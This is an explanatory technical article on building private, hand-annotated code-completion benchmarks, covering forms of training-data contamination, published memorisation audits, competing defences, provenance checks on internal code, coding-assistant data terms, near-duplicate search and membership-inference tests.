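# Building Private, Hand-Annotated Code-Completion Benchmarks to Avoid Training-Data Contamination

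## What a private code-completion benchmark is

A private code-completion benchmark is a set of programming tasks that an organisation builds from its own source code to measure how well language models complete code. Each task is a real function with all or the last part of its body removed. The model writes the missing part, and the evaluator compares the result with what the developers originally wrote. The benchmark is private because the source code has never been public and the organisation does not publish the tasks. In a hand-annotated benchmark, experienced developers, rather than a script, choose and label the functions.

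People put a lot of work into building private benchmarks, even though thousands of public tasks are free to download, because of how code models learn.

### How a code model learns

A code model is a language model that writes or completes program code. It handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as `return`, a bracket or half of a long variable name. In basic training, the model predicts each token of a file from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A programmer usually has code below the cursor as well as above it, so many developers of code models also use fill-in-the-middle training. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) describes how this procedure moves a span from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model predicts the span using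 the text from both sides. Meta trained its Code Llama models this way, and they can fill in code at the cursor without further training, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

The files come largely from public repositories, which hold a project's code and a record of every change to it. Older training sets took one snapshot of each repository. Newer ones often include the history too, either as full versions of each file or as individual edits (Chopra, 2026, *Git History Is a Pangenome*). In a random sample of 306 public repositories, Chopra found that the history of a typical one holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. Dataset builders do remove some test material. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from a deduplicated collection of public repositories in 14 languages, then drops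 the repositories behind SWE-bench, a well-known public benchmark, and every file with solutions to three other benchmarks.

Repetition is one of the better predictors of memorisation. von Arx and Dieudonné trained models of three billion parameters on web text mixed with book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They gave a model 100 tokens of an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model gave that exact continuation a probability of at least 0.1%, or about 81% per token. Extraction rose with the number of repetitions. For code, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested current models by giving them the first 40% of a block of changed code from a public repository. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 19.2% of the benchmark's blocks almost word for word. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did so for between 1.7% and 9.7%, about the same as their rates on code written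 after their training data ended. A near-verbatim continuation is therefore not proof of memorisation by itself, because some code is predictable.

### Completing a function

Function-level completion means writing all or the rest of a function's body, based on the surrounding code.

The smaller task is completing a line, which a code editor can offer every time the programmer pauses. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CARET*, point out that one reference line is a reasonable stand-in for correctness, because a single statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a function body. An evaluator can therefore check for an exact match. *Seed-Coder* (2025) limits output to 50 tokens for a line and 256 for a function body.

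Writing a function body also requires planning what to call, in what order, and what to do when a call fails. The names needed are often in other files. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those files matter. It built 2,324 function-level tasks from open-source repositories in five languages and ran tests on the results. Direct prompting produced 48.8% correct functions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, reached 71.7% with a method that first searches the repository for relevant code and adds it to the prompt. This technique is called retrieval-augmented completion, and the code it searches is the retrieval corpus.

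The larger task is resolving a whole issue. The model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and making edits in a loop. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the agent gets an entire codebase and a bug report or feature request, and has to produce a change that resolves it and passes the project's tests. These tasks have become large. In the 100 tasks commissioned from working engineers for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Agents took a median of 33 to 166 steps per attempt, depending on the model.

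In basic function-level completion, the model gets one prompt and gives one answer, and it can't run the code or look anything up. A team can learn a good deal from a function-level benchmark about the completion tool in its editor, but much less about how well an agent would handle a ticket.

### The parts of a test item

A test item consists of one function to complete, its prompt, its reference completion and its labels. The example below is an invented C++ function that reads a user's quota from a key-value store (a simple database that returns the value stored under a given key) and retries if the read fails.

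```cpp
// Reads the user's quota from the key-value store; retries if a read fails.
// Returns 0 on success. A user with no record has the default quota.
int GetUserQuota(KvClient& kv, uint64_t uid, int64_t* quota) {
    const std::string key = MakeQuotaKey(uid);
    std::string value;
    for (int i = 0; i < kMaxKvRetries; ++i) {
        int ret = kv.Get(key, &value);
        if (ret == kKvOk) return ParseQuota(value, quota);
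        if (ret == kKvNotFound) { *quota = kDefaultQuota; return 0; }
        SleepMs(kKvRetryDelayMs);
    }
    return kErrQuotaUnavailable;
}
```

As a test item it might look like this:

| Part | In the quota item |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The code above the function in the same file, the two comment lines, and the line with the function's name and parameters |
| Reference completion | The ten lines that follow, down to the closing brace |
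| Context label | From `kv_client.h`: the declaration of `KvClient::Get`, its return codes and the retry constants. From `quota_util.h`: `MakeQuotaKey`, `ParseQuota`, the default quota and the error code |
| Difficulty grade | Easy: the retry loop is a common pattern |

The reference completion is the code the developers wrote. An annotator adds the context label, which lists the other code or documentation the function needs, and the difficulty grade, which rates how hard the function is to complete. In *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned both to functions from the private C++ code of WeChat, the Chinese messaging service.

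The context label is the less obvious of the two. Any competent code model can write a retry loop, but the prompt alone doesn't show that `Get` returns a status code and puts the value in its second argument. In many libraries a failed read throws an exception instead, and a model that followed that convention here would write plausible code that doesn't work. A subtler mistake would be to treat "not found" like any other failure, so that every new user waits through all the retries and then gets an error.

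Wang and colleagues write a completion item as a tuple (*X_l*, *X_r*, *R*, *y*), where *X_l* is the code to the left of the gap, *X_r* is the code to its right, *R* is the repository's other files, and *y* is the reference completion. In a hand-annotated item, a developer uses the context label to mark the few pieces of *R* they think matter. An automatic system would have to search for those pieces.

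### Three forms of contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) defines it more broadly, as any procedure that leaks a test set during training so that the set is no longer unseen. The broader definition is useful because a model's score can be inflated even when its training data contains no copies of the test items.

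The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy. If the quota function had ever been in a public repository, a model might have trained on those ten lines. Public test sets spread quickly. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the prompts of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Training on version histories adds more copies, since every new version of a file includes whatever code was left unchanged. Chopra looked at the bug fixes that SWE-bench uses as answers and found that a fix was still present in a median of 18 later versions of the files it had changed.

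A near-duplicate is code that matches other code except for small changes such as renamed variables. Renaming `uid` to `user_id` throughout the quota function leaves its meaning unchanged, but a filter that looks for identical files will now miss it. The usual remedy is MinHash, which estimates the fraction of all distinct short token sequences in two files that appear in both. It then groups files that score above a threshold, which was 0.7 for The Stack v2, a large public training set. MinHash still keeps one file from each group, and Chopra warns that this file may well be a version containing the answer.

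Two pieces of code can also differ but solve the same problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such pairs semantic duplicates. In one of their examples, two functions flatten a nested list, one with an explicit stack and the other by calling itself. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, another public set of short Python tasks. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they found.

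The boundary between contamination and ordinary learning is unclear. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) grades the overlap between a test task and a training task as functionally identical, nearly identical, shared logic or unrelated. Finding the largest number in a list is nearly identical to finding the largest number and its position. Finding the longest string in a list only shares logic with the same task plus a rule for ties. *TRACER* also discards pairs in which either task is trivial, because basic operations appear everywhere and their reappearance does not necessarily mean that anything leaked. The same difficulty arises with the quota function, since public code is full of loops that retry a database read, and users want a model to learn that pattern. Contamination becomes a concern when the model has been trained on the quota function itself, or on one so similar that the model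 could recall it instead of writing a new one.

The third form is indirect exposure, for example through synthetic data, which consists of exercises and answers that one model generates to train another. Matton and colleagues found many equivalents of HumanEval prompts in evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of about 110,000 prompts. They could not tell whether the test had leaked into the set or whether there are so few distinct short, self-contained Python puzzles that any large collection will cover most of them. Either way, the effect on interpreting a HumanEval score is much the same.

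The other route is repeated model selection. Developers who choose between versions of a model by their scores on one test end up with the version that suits that test, even if no item entered the training data. Matton and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. Keeping the code private doesn't prevent this. If a team tries forty prompt templates on the same hundred functions and keeps the best, it has fitted the template to those functions, and the winning score will overstate how well the template works on other code.

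### The argument for private code

Private code guards against copies and near-copies in the training data because a model cannot have memorised code that its trainers could not collect. Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, which compared the performance of OpenAI's models on open-source code and on Microsoft's own code. They wrote that the Microsoft code had never been in any setting from which OpenAI could have gathered training data.

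Besides restricting access, Vrdoljak and colleagues list using only tasks newer than the model and writing new tasks whose solutions nobody publishes. The first defence stops working as soon as a newer model comes out. For the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues took code only under licences such as the GPL, because they expected the conditions on reuse to deter commercial developers from training on it. This protection depends on developers choosing to avoid the code. For another 276 problems, they bought access to startups' private repositories, so the protection doesn't depend on that choice.

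One of the argument's two premises is that the code was unavailable for training. A repository that is private today may once have been public. Microsoft's products contain open-source components, and the company has published parts of some products, so Ahmed and colleagues checked by hand that their sampled files were not public. The quota function would fail such a check if its author had adapted it from an online tutorial. The premise also has to hold separately for each model tested, including any whose developer has since received the code through a coding assistant.

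The other premise is that the benchmark's code resembles the code one cares about. This is mostly true when a company tests models on its own functions for its own programmers, though even there a hundred functions from the storage team may be a poor guide to how models will perform on the mobile app. Outsiders have more reason to be careful. Ahmed and colleagues expected private code to differ in its naming standards, conventions and in-house libraries. They found that models completed private C# about as well as open-source C#, but did significantly worse on private C++ than on open-source C++. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) compares one set of proprietary Java issues with a public benchmark. The private issues had much shorter descriptions and much larger fixes, which changed 362 lines on average.

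The two premises conflict to some extent. The more unusual a codebase is, the less likely it is that a model was trained on anything like it, but the less a score on it indicates about performance on other code. A low score may also reflect unfamiliar names and libraries rather than the absence of memorised answers. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference in kind between training code and test code.

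The work follows a fairly fixed order. A team first decides whether it needs a private benchmark, then checks that the code never reached a training set. Its developers choose functions and turn them into test items. They label the context each item needs, grade the item's difficulty and check one another's labels. Then they run the models, score the completions and interpret the scores. The team keeps the items secret and up to date for as long as anyone relies on the results.

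## Deciding whether a private benchmark is needed

Building a private benchmark takes experienced developers away from other work. It is worth doing only if contamination distorts public scores enough to change a decision and no less labour-intensive defence would work.

### How much contamination raises scores

The early measurements used models whose training data was public, so researchers could search it directly. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public training sets, the Pile and the Stack, for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. They slid each solution along the training code one character at a time and measured how many edits separated the two texts. They then rescored the 500 closest matches with Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares syntax trees and so ignores names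 and spacing. They kept the higher of the two scores, and a score of 100 meant that the solution was in the model's training data.

By this measure, the Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of MBPP's, even though its makers had already used string matching to filter out both benchmarks. The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's and 3.6% of MBPP's. StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions were in the Stack and 33.8% of the others.

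Easy problems might be more common in public code, so Riddell and colleagues looked at how another model did on the same problems. CodeGen-NL had trained on the Pile, which contains only 2 of the 104 MBPP solutions found in the Stack. The model solved 11.5% of those 104 problems, compared with 19.6% of all MBPP problems. The 104 problems were therefore not easy, and StarCoderBase's success on them probably came from memorization. The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile are also in the Stack.

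Contamination also exaggerated the differences between models. StarCoderBase led Pythia, a model trained on the Pile, by 23.8 points on MBPP. When Riddell and colleagues removed problems that had close matches in each model's training data, the lead shrank to 13.9 points, though the ranking stayed the same.

Matton and colleagues did see rankings change when they tested models on LBPP, their new set of 161 Python problems. Every model did worse than on HumanEval, and Mistral Large fell from 92% to 50%, and from first place to fifth. Much of that drop is due to difficulty, since the annotators had to write problems that a strong model could not solve. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. Adding the synthetic dataset evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Cohere's Command R model raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but did not change its LBPP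 score.

Deleting leaked items may not be enough to repair a test. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP. Accuracy rose by 17 points on that half and by 9 points on the half the model had not seen. Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the two halves by 2 and 7 points, respectively. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, so the model had got better at MBPP rather than at programming in general.

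Some exposure seems harmless. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates four cases: the model has seen only a task's input, only its output, both in different places, or both together. For the large models tested, LLaMA and StarCoder, only seeing both together made a difference, raising similarity scores for generated code by between 5.6% and 21.8%. Completion tasks usually fall into this last case. In any file that contains the quota function, its opening line is directly above its body, so a model that trains on the file sees the prompt and the answer together.

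### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Those models are now old, and most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so an auditor has to look for contamination by testing what a model can recite. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that engineers selected from SWE-bench as fair and solvable.

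For each problem, OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns, and could change its approach based on earlier answers or supply the opening words of the other model's reply. After every turn, a judge model graded how much new detail about the problem had been revealed. Because GPT-5's questions might have revealed the answer, a second judge model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the published examples by hand.

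All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one Django problem, Gemini produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word.

OpenAI had first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not mention. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from Django's release notes. Memorisation helps more when tests are unfair, and unfair tests were common. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently. It stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro at the time. Anthropic kept using the set but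 left out problems that showed signs of memorisation, according to the Claude Opus 4.7 release notes as described in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents.

OpenAI published examples of memorization but no rate, and it did not estimate how many points memorization added to scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) attempted both in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They gave each model a problem's identifier and revealed the description piece by piece, while human experts looked for details the model had not yet been given. Every model produced such details for more than 65% of the problems and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model could sometimes guess from general knowledge of the project.

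To measure how much familiarity with the repositories raised scores, researchers reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near each bug, without changing what the program did. The success rates of four models then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On problems written after the models' release, the same changes did not lower the success rate, although the agents had to work longer. The changes therefore don't seem to have made the problems themselves much harder, so the drop is a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity had raised the scores.

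Exposure does not always lead to copying, though. The reference changes for *SWE Atlas* are also public, yet Opus 4.7's successful solutions had a Jaccard similarity to them of only 0.10, where 1 means identical content. Even so, a model can remember where a change belongs and write it differently.

### Comparing the defences

Private code is one of five common ways to reduce these effects.

| Defence | What it assumes | What it costs | How it fails |
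|---|---|---|---|
| Code newer than the training cutoff | The tester knows the cutoff, and newer code is really new | Fresh code for every new generation of models | New code often repeats old code |
| Code under copyleft licences | Model developers avoid it | A narrower choice of projects | Other people copy it elsewhere |
| Rewriting existing items | Memory depends on names, layout and wording | Rewriting, then proving that behaviour hasn't changed | The model recognises the problem anyway, or the new version is unnatural |
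| Writing new problems | The authors don't reuse old ones, and their inventions resemble real work | Skilled authors and reviewers | The problems leak once published, or are too artificial |
| Private code | No model developer has ever had it | Developers' time and strict access control | An old public copy exists, or testing exposes the items |

A date cutoff works well for programming contests, whose organisers set new problems each time. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contest problems in 12 programming languages. The monthly scores of the ten best models dropped in steps where the problems became newer than the models' training data, and stayed lower.

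Models can do better on ordinary code written after their training data ended than on older code. In *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024) sampled 384 public Python functions from each year between 2018 and 2023 and had eight models complete the last statement of each. They added a sample from after October 2023, by which time all the models' training data had ended. Every model did better on that sample than on functions from any year between 2018 and 2022. Cao and colleagues suspect that AI assistants had written part of the newer code, which would make it easier for similar models to predict. The newer functions may also have been tidier, because they came from GitHub repositories with more than 50 stars, while most of the older ones came from a broad collection of public code. Comparing old code with new is therefore a poor way to measure contamination unless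 the two are otherwise alike.

*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2026) shows the practical limits of relying on a date cutoff. The researchers trained small models to complete code in Pharo, which has only about 2,000 public repositories. They trained on repositories created before June 2024 and tested on 22 created later. The original training data of one base model, Qwen2.5 Coder, ended in February 2024. They could not establish the date for the other, Mellum, and wrote that they could not guarantee a clean test. The June 2024 cutoff offered no assurance for the newer models they used as comparisons, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

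Kier and colleagues also used two sets of programming exercises. To keep the solutions out of their training data, they deleted every method that shared an 8-gram (a run of eight consecutive tokens) with a reference solution. This is an easy way to catch copied passages, but it misses reworded solutions and can't remove anything from the data Qwen and Mellum had already been trained on.

The copyleft licences that Deng and colleagues relied on, such as the GPL, don't stop anyone from copying the code elsewhere. An undated audit with *AgentSeal*, a tool that searches public sources for benchmark material, covered all 731 problems in the public, copyleft-licensed part of SWE-Bench Pro. It found text from the reference fixes of 234 problems, or 32%, in repositories other than the original. For 148 problems, the hidden tests were visible in the original public change. The auditors warn that they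 don't know when the copies appeared, that some may be forks or other evaluators' files, and that public availability doesn't prove any model trained on them. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro, it found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and no model recited a complete fix. The licences may explain this, but the set is also about two years younger than SWE-bench, so its answers have had less time to spread.

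Rewriting lets a team keep using an existing test, and the disguised repositories show that it can work. Simple automatic edits are less dependable. When Cao and colleagues swapped `while` and `for` loops, all eight models' scores rose by 1.7 to 11.4 points. (The percentages fit a set of 122 functions rather than 384, so the edited set may contain only functions with loops, which may be easier to complete.) Replacing variable names with synonyms raised or lowered scores by less than four points. It also introduced errors of meaning, such as changing `encoded` to `ciphered` in code that encrypts nothing. A model that does worse on such a name may be misled by it rather than unable to recall the original code. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by running each project's tests on the rewritten code and having people inspect 100 samples of every kind of change, though the first check requires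 a working test suite.

Writing problems from scratch gives the most control over content but takes the most skilled labour. The annotators for LBPP had competitive programming experience, did not copy from the web or from language models, and cited their inspirations. Reviewers still rejected about a third of the problems as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. Matton and colleagues estimated that a single good example costs dozens of dollars or more, and they published the set accepting that it would leak.

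Language models can help write benchmark items. For *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), three models drafted 2,052 completion items in six programming languages, and 1,800 remained after automatic checks and a review of each item by two people. The most common reason for rejection was oversimplified or "textbook-perfect" code. Reviewers can remove such items, but a model that has never seen a company's in-house libraries can't write realistic items about them.

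Private code makes a benchmark realistic without anyone having to invent problems. But outsiders have to take the results on trust because they can't inspect the items or the failures. Testing can also leak the benchmark. Matton and colleagues point out that a company serving a model over the internet receives the test prompts and may later use some of its users' prompts as training data. A private benchmark can therefore stay clean for models the team runs itself but gradually become contaminated for hosted ones.

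### Who still needs function-level tests

A function-level benchmark is a poor predictor of how an agent handles whole tickets, so teams that work only through agents have little need for one. Function-level tests remain useful where a model has to produce code in a single attempt.

The largest such group is the makers of in-editor completion tools, which must return suggestions while the programmer is still typing. *DevBench* comes mainly from Microsoft, whose researchers derived its task categories from more than a billion anonymised completion interactions. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded. The best model passed 43.5% of the items on a single attempt, so completion was still far from solved at that point.

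Other 2026 completion benchmarks address narrower questions. *Delulu* (2026) tests whether models refer to things that don't exist, such as an undefined variable, when they fill a gap in code. *C³-Bench* (2026) also gives the model an instruction about how to write the missing code. Open-source models that had matched commercial ones on older completion tests fell well behind on this one, which *C³-Bench* interprets as a sign of overfitting to the older tests. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) includes a task in which the model sees about half of a Django method and writes the rest, which is checked with Django's own tests.

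All three draw on public material. *C³-Bench* reuses HumanEval, and Django is the project whose fixes GPT-5.2 and Gemini reproduced from memory in OpenAI's tests. All three are good sources of ideas for what to test, but a company choosing a completion tool still has reason to check the results on its own code.

Firms that host small models need completion tests for a different reason. They often train the models further and have to know whether each step helped. After compression, the largest Pharo model needs 4.3 gigabytes of memory and runs on a recent laptop. In one test, gaps began at random points in a statement, and the original model filled 45.2% of them correctly. A first round of training on Pharo code reduced this to 27.7%, even though it improved the model's results on gaps that matched complete units of syntax. A second round, with more realistic gaps, raised the score to 52.8%,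 close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 51.5%. Without the random-gap test, Kier and colleagues could have stopped after the first round and shipped a worse completion tool.

A firm that is not allowed to send its code outside has the strongest case for building a private benchmark. It can use only models that run on its own machines, and it can't compare them with hosted models on its real code. Its test prompts also stay on those machines, so the benchmark is much less likely to leak.

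### When private annotation is worth its cost

Privacy and annotation solve different problems, and a team can use one without the other. Private code addresses contamination, and a script can extract a few hundred functions from a private repository with little effort and no labels. Annotation adds the developers' choice of functions, the context labels and the difficulty grades.

A team needs private code when a decision, such as which model to license or host, depends on completion quality and public scores can't settle it. The size of the lead is a rough guide. In the disguised repositories, familiarity raised one model's score by 6.0 points and another's by 14.4, a difference of 8.4. In the 2024 comparison of StarCoderBase with Pythia, removing the closely matched problems cut the lead by 9.9 points. These are only two cases, and neither tested in-editor completion, but they suggest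 treating a lead of less than about ten points on an old public test as unproven. A larger lead is probably real but may not carry over to a codebase full of in-house libraries, which is a reason to use private code even if contamination is not a concern.

The next step is to run the candidates on the unlabelled functions. If one of them wins clearly, the team can stop there.

Annotation is worth the effort when a team needs to know why completions fail, usually because it is building retrieval-augmented completion. If a completion is wrong, the context label shows whether the search missed the necessary code or the model received it and used it incorrectly, and those faults need different fixes. Contaminated functions would be especially misleading here, because a model that has memorized a function doesn't need the retrieved code, and the search would appear to contribute nothing. The labels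 must also be reliable, and the items must stay private long enough to be reused. A team that can't spare developers who know the codebase, or that expects to make the decision only once, should stay with the unlabelled private set.

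## Checking that the code was never in training data

Private code may have reached a training set years before anyone planned a benchmark. A team should check for this before annotation begins, so that developers don't spend hours labelling functions the team later has to throw out. Checking each file's history takes the least computing. Searching public code takes far more, and tests on the models themselves are the least reliable.

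### Tracing each file's history

Version control records when a file entered the repository and who added it. A file probably came from outside if it arrived complete in one large commit, carries another project's licence notice or sits in a folder called `third_party`. A restrictive licence on the original doesn't show that the code stayed out of training data. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) points out that all large open datasets contain a lot of copied code, even between projects with different licences.

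Private code also becomes public when a company releases part of a product or ships a development kit with its source code. The team has to compare its files with everything the company has published, as Microsoft's researchers did by hand.

Private code may also have entered training data if its repository was once public. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Lasso saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories. The repository in question had previously been public, and Microsoft's search engine Bing still had its pages, according to Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025). Lasso then found more than 20,000 such repositories, from over 16,000 organisations, whose contents Microsoft's Copilot chatbot could retrieve from Bing's cache. It named Tencent among the companies affected but did not identify the code. Microsoft restricted public access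 to the cache in January 2025.

The case proves that outsiders can keep copies of a repository after its owner makes it private, but not that any model trained on those copies, because Copilot was looking the files up. The useful record for the benchmark team is the hosting service's log of when each repository changed between public and private.

Leaks are harder to trace, since the company may not know about them. The security site DShield notes that Common Crawl, a copy of the web that developers often use to train language models, contains API keys and other secrets. Their owners presumably never meant to publish them, and source code can leak in the same way. A team can check its security incident records. It can also search the web for names that exist only in-house, such as `kErrQuotaUnavailable`, and searching for a single name gives away very little about the code.

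### What coding assistants collect

Developers may also have shared the code themselves by using a coding assistant. GitHub has trained models for its Copilot coding assistant on interaction data from Microsoft employees. This data includes prompts, snippets and the code around the cursor, so it very likely includes some of Microsoft's internal code. Anyone who repeats the 2024 comparison of Microsoft's code with open-source code can no longer assume that none of the models were trained on the internal code.

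The current terms of four widely used assistants, shown below, come from GitHub's announcement, Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| Assistant | Provider may train on the code | Provider doesn't train on the code | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ plans since 24 April 2026, unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise plans, and repositories an enterprise owns | GitHub leaves stored private repositories alone but may use private code that Copilot processes |
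| Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max plans, if the training setting is on | Team, Enterprise and API, unless the customer opts in | Anthropic keeps transcripts sent with the `/feedback` command for five years |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Individual plans, unless the user opts out | Business, Enterprise and API, unless the customer opts in | Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments |
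| Cursor | Accounts with Privacy Mode off | Accounts with Privacy Mode on | Requests pass through Cursor's servers even if the user supplies an API key |

For most of these tools, the terms depend on the developer's account rather than on who owns the code, so one engineer with a personal subscription can expose files that the company's own contract protects. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal Copilot plans for university code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval.

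Terms also change. Anthropic introduced its training choice for individual plans in August 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, and GitHub's change came eight months later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor launched Origin, a code-hosting service, in August 2026, with the service on by default for paid plans and no published data terms. A team therefore needs to know which tools, plans and settings its developers used over the whole life of the code, and few companies will have a complete record.

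### Searching public code for near-duplicates

A file's history won't reveal that its author adapted a function from a tutorial. Finding that out means comparing the private functions with public code, usually by n-gram matching:

1. Split the code into tokens, ignoring spaces and line breaks.
2. List every n-gram, or run of *n* consecutive tokens. With *n* = 5, the first run covers tokens 1 to 5, the next covers tokens 2 to 6, and so on.
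3. Divide the number of different runs that appear in both pieces of code by the number that appear in either. The result is their Jaccard similarity.

Fingerprint matching makes this fast enough for large collections. A hash function turns each run into a number, and identical runs always produce the same number. The program keeps a sample of these numbers, for example the smallest in each stretch of code, and looks them up in an index of public code.

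The quota function has 99 tokens, counting each name, number and symbol as one, and 93 different 5-token runs. Suppose a public copy has `user_id` instead of `uid`. Ten runs change, so the two versions share 83 runs out of 103, a similarity of 0.81. A filter with a threshold of 0.7, like the one for The Stack v2, would still catch the copy. Now suppose the copier has also renamed `kv`, `key`, `value`, `ret` and `quota`. The versions share only 33 runs out of 153, and the similarity falls to 0.22. One statement is enough to see why:

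```cpp
int ret = kv.Get(key, &value);          // original
int status = store.Get(lookup, &data);  // renamed copy
```

Each of the nine 5-token runs in this statement includes at least one renamed variable, so none of them match. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder before listing the runs makes the two versions of the function identical, with a similarity of 1. Comparing syntax trees with Dolos has much the same effect.

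Neither text comparison nor syntax-tree comparison is enough alone. Riddell and colleagues found a commented-out copy of one MBPP solution that scored 91 out of 100 on text similarity but 0 on syntax-tree similarity, because a comment has no syntax tree. They also matched a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different with one called `is_simple`, which applies the same test to a graph. These two functions scored 79 on text and 93 on syntax, but they may well have been written independently, since there are few ways to write a two-line check.

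Riddell and colleagues inspected matches by hand and found that those scoring below about 72 were no longer relevant. But deleting every function with a match above that threshold could remove most of a benchmark. In their comparison of HumanEval with the Stack, 63.4% of the problems had a match above 80, and 39.6% had one above 90. A sensible rule is to have a developer review every match above about 70 and drop only the functions that are copies. For runs with placeholder names, 0.7 is a reasonable starting threshold. The team can test it by altering some of its own functions, hiding them among public files and lowering the threshold until the search finds them.

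*QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, searched public repositories for code with syntax trees similar to its own. Experts reviewed the matches, then rewrote or discarded the duplicates. Discarding duplicates is better for functions from a real codebase, because a rewritten function is no longer what the developers wrote.

The program should compare each private function with stretches of public code of about the same length, rather than with whole files. If a public file with 2,000 different runs contained an exact copy of the quota function, the similarity between the function and the whole file would still be less than 0.05. The team should also download the public code and search it on its own machines, because pasting private functions into an online search tool would leak them.

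This takes a lot of computing. The Stack v2 exceeds 90 terabytes, and Riddell and colleagues estimated that searching just the Python files of its smaller predecessor for MBPP would take 520,000 processor hours, so they used Dolos only on the closest text matches. For the StarCoder models' training data, a tool called Data Portraits stores hashed runs in a compact form, which lets a tester check whether a run is probably present without downloading the files. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that such compact records work only for passages above a certain length. They can therefore miss short functions. No search can cover the undisclosed training data of most leading models.

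### Testing the models

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour, usually the probabilities it assigns, whether a particular text was in its training data. A common measure is perplexity:

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x_t* | *x_1*, …, *x_{t−1}*) )

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text *x*, and P is the probability the model gives to each actual token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so low perplexity suggests exposure. But perplexity is also low for any predictable code, such as the quota function's retry loop. Di and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell contamination from generalisation using methods that rely on model behaviour.

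The 2026 Poisoned Chalice competition tested how well researchers could overcome this. The organisers, Katzy and colleagues, took seen files from a subset of The Stack v2 and unseen files from The Heap, a dataset without near-duplicates of The Stack v2. To stop entrants from exploiting differences in vocabulary, they trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their words and kept only the files it misclassified. Entrants developed their methods on StarCoder2 models. The organisers then ran the methods on new files, and on a second model, Mellum, that they had held back.

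They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random seen file above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The winning method, SERSEM, scored 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, so it put nearly a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. The only other entry and three standard methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and text strings. It also examines the model's internal activations, so a team needs the model's weights to use it.

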